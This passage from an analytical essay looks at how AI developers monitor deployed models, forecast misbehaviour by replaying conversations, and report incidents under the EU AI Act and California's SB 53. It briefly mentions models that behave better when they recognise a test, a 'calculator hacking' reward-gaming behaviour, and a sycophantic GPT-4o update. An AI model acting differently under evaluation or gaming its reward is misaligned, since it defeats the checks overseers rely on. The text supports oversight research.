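Models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A good score on replayed conversations is therefore less likely to result from the model recognising that it is being tested.

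But the same grading model scores the replies before and after release. If it misses some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the outcome will both be too low and will still agree. The outcome is also the rate of bad replies, not the rate of people harmed by them. In nuclear safety terms, the study tests whether one measure of precursors predicts a later measure of the same precursors.

New kinds of failure are harder to detect. The researchers report that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. They already knew about this behaviour, and they call the result limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common example. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

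The study also covers ordinary weeks, which the incident reviews do not. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time. Whatever the cause, an alarm set to trigger at a 50% rise could easily go off in a week when the company had released nothing.

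Outsiders can do a less accurate version of this exercise without a company's logs. The researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### The value of a reading that stays flat

A metric that did not move during an incident can still be informative. In April 2026, Anthropic could quickly confirm that its servers were working normally, which narrowed the search to Claude Code and related products. Developers can also learn from a flat reading that a metric covers less than they believed, as Cruise should have learned from its clean injury record after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

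How much reassurance it gives in advance depends on the hit rate. Suppose 10% of updates are bad, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

| Test's hit rate | Chance that an update is bad after it passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |

Passing the first test is strong evidence that an update is good. The last test flags good and bad updates equally often, so passing it provides no evidence either way.

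Published reviews can't show which kind of test a company has, because they cover only the failures that got through. If a company's evaluations stop nine out of ten bad updates, their hit rate is 90%, but every review will describe a miss. The finding that users noticed faults first has a similar weakness, since a fault that no user notices rarely gets a review. Companies could correct this by publishing how many updates their tests stopped, and why.

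The reviews probably cannot be pooled either. The GPT-4o update, the server faults and the Tumbler Ridge account have almost nothing in common except that a language model was involved. The models also change, and none of the Claude models in Anthropic's 2025 log appears in its 2026 review. The NRC could compare a failed generator with a stuck valve by estimating the chance of core damage from each, but nobody has a common measure for flattery and corrupted text.

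### What a usable review would record

The two most detailed reviews supply only some of what an analyst needs to score an indicator:

| Item | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of each metric | general type only | general type only |
| Threshold in force | none given | none given |
| Reading at the time | in words | in words, plus one figure calculated later |
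| Uneventful periods | none | none |
| First signal | before launch, no date | early March |
| Response | April 27 and 28 | April 7, 10 and 20 |

Both reviews date events well but leave out many of the figures. A company that had saved its launch reports could supply most of them in an afternoon, and they would reveal little to a competitor.

The law does not require most of these items either. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems have up to 15 days to report one, or 10 days if someone has died. Under Article 73, they must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. This helps with backtests, which may need the original model.

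Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to track and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary EU code of practice from 2025, their reports should include start and end dates, the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. This comes closest to a usable record, though the list does not include thresholds or readings from uneventful periods.

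California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires much less. Developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The definition is narrow and covers events such as injuries from a loss of control over a model, so neither the GPT-4o update nor Anthropic's faults would have qualified. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outside analysts will have to rely on the state's anonymised annual summaries, which are due to begin in 2027.
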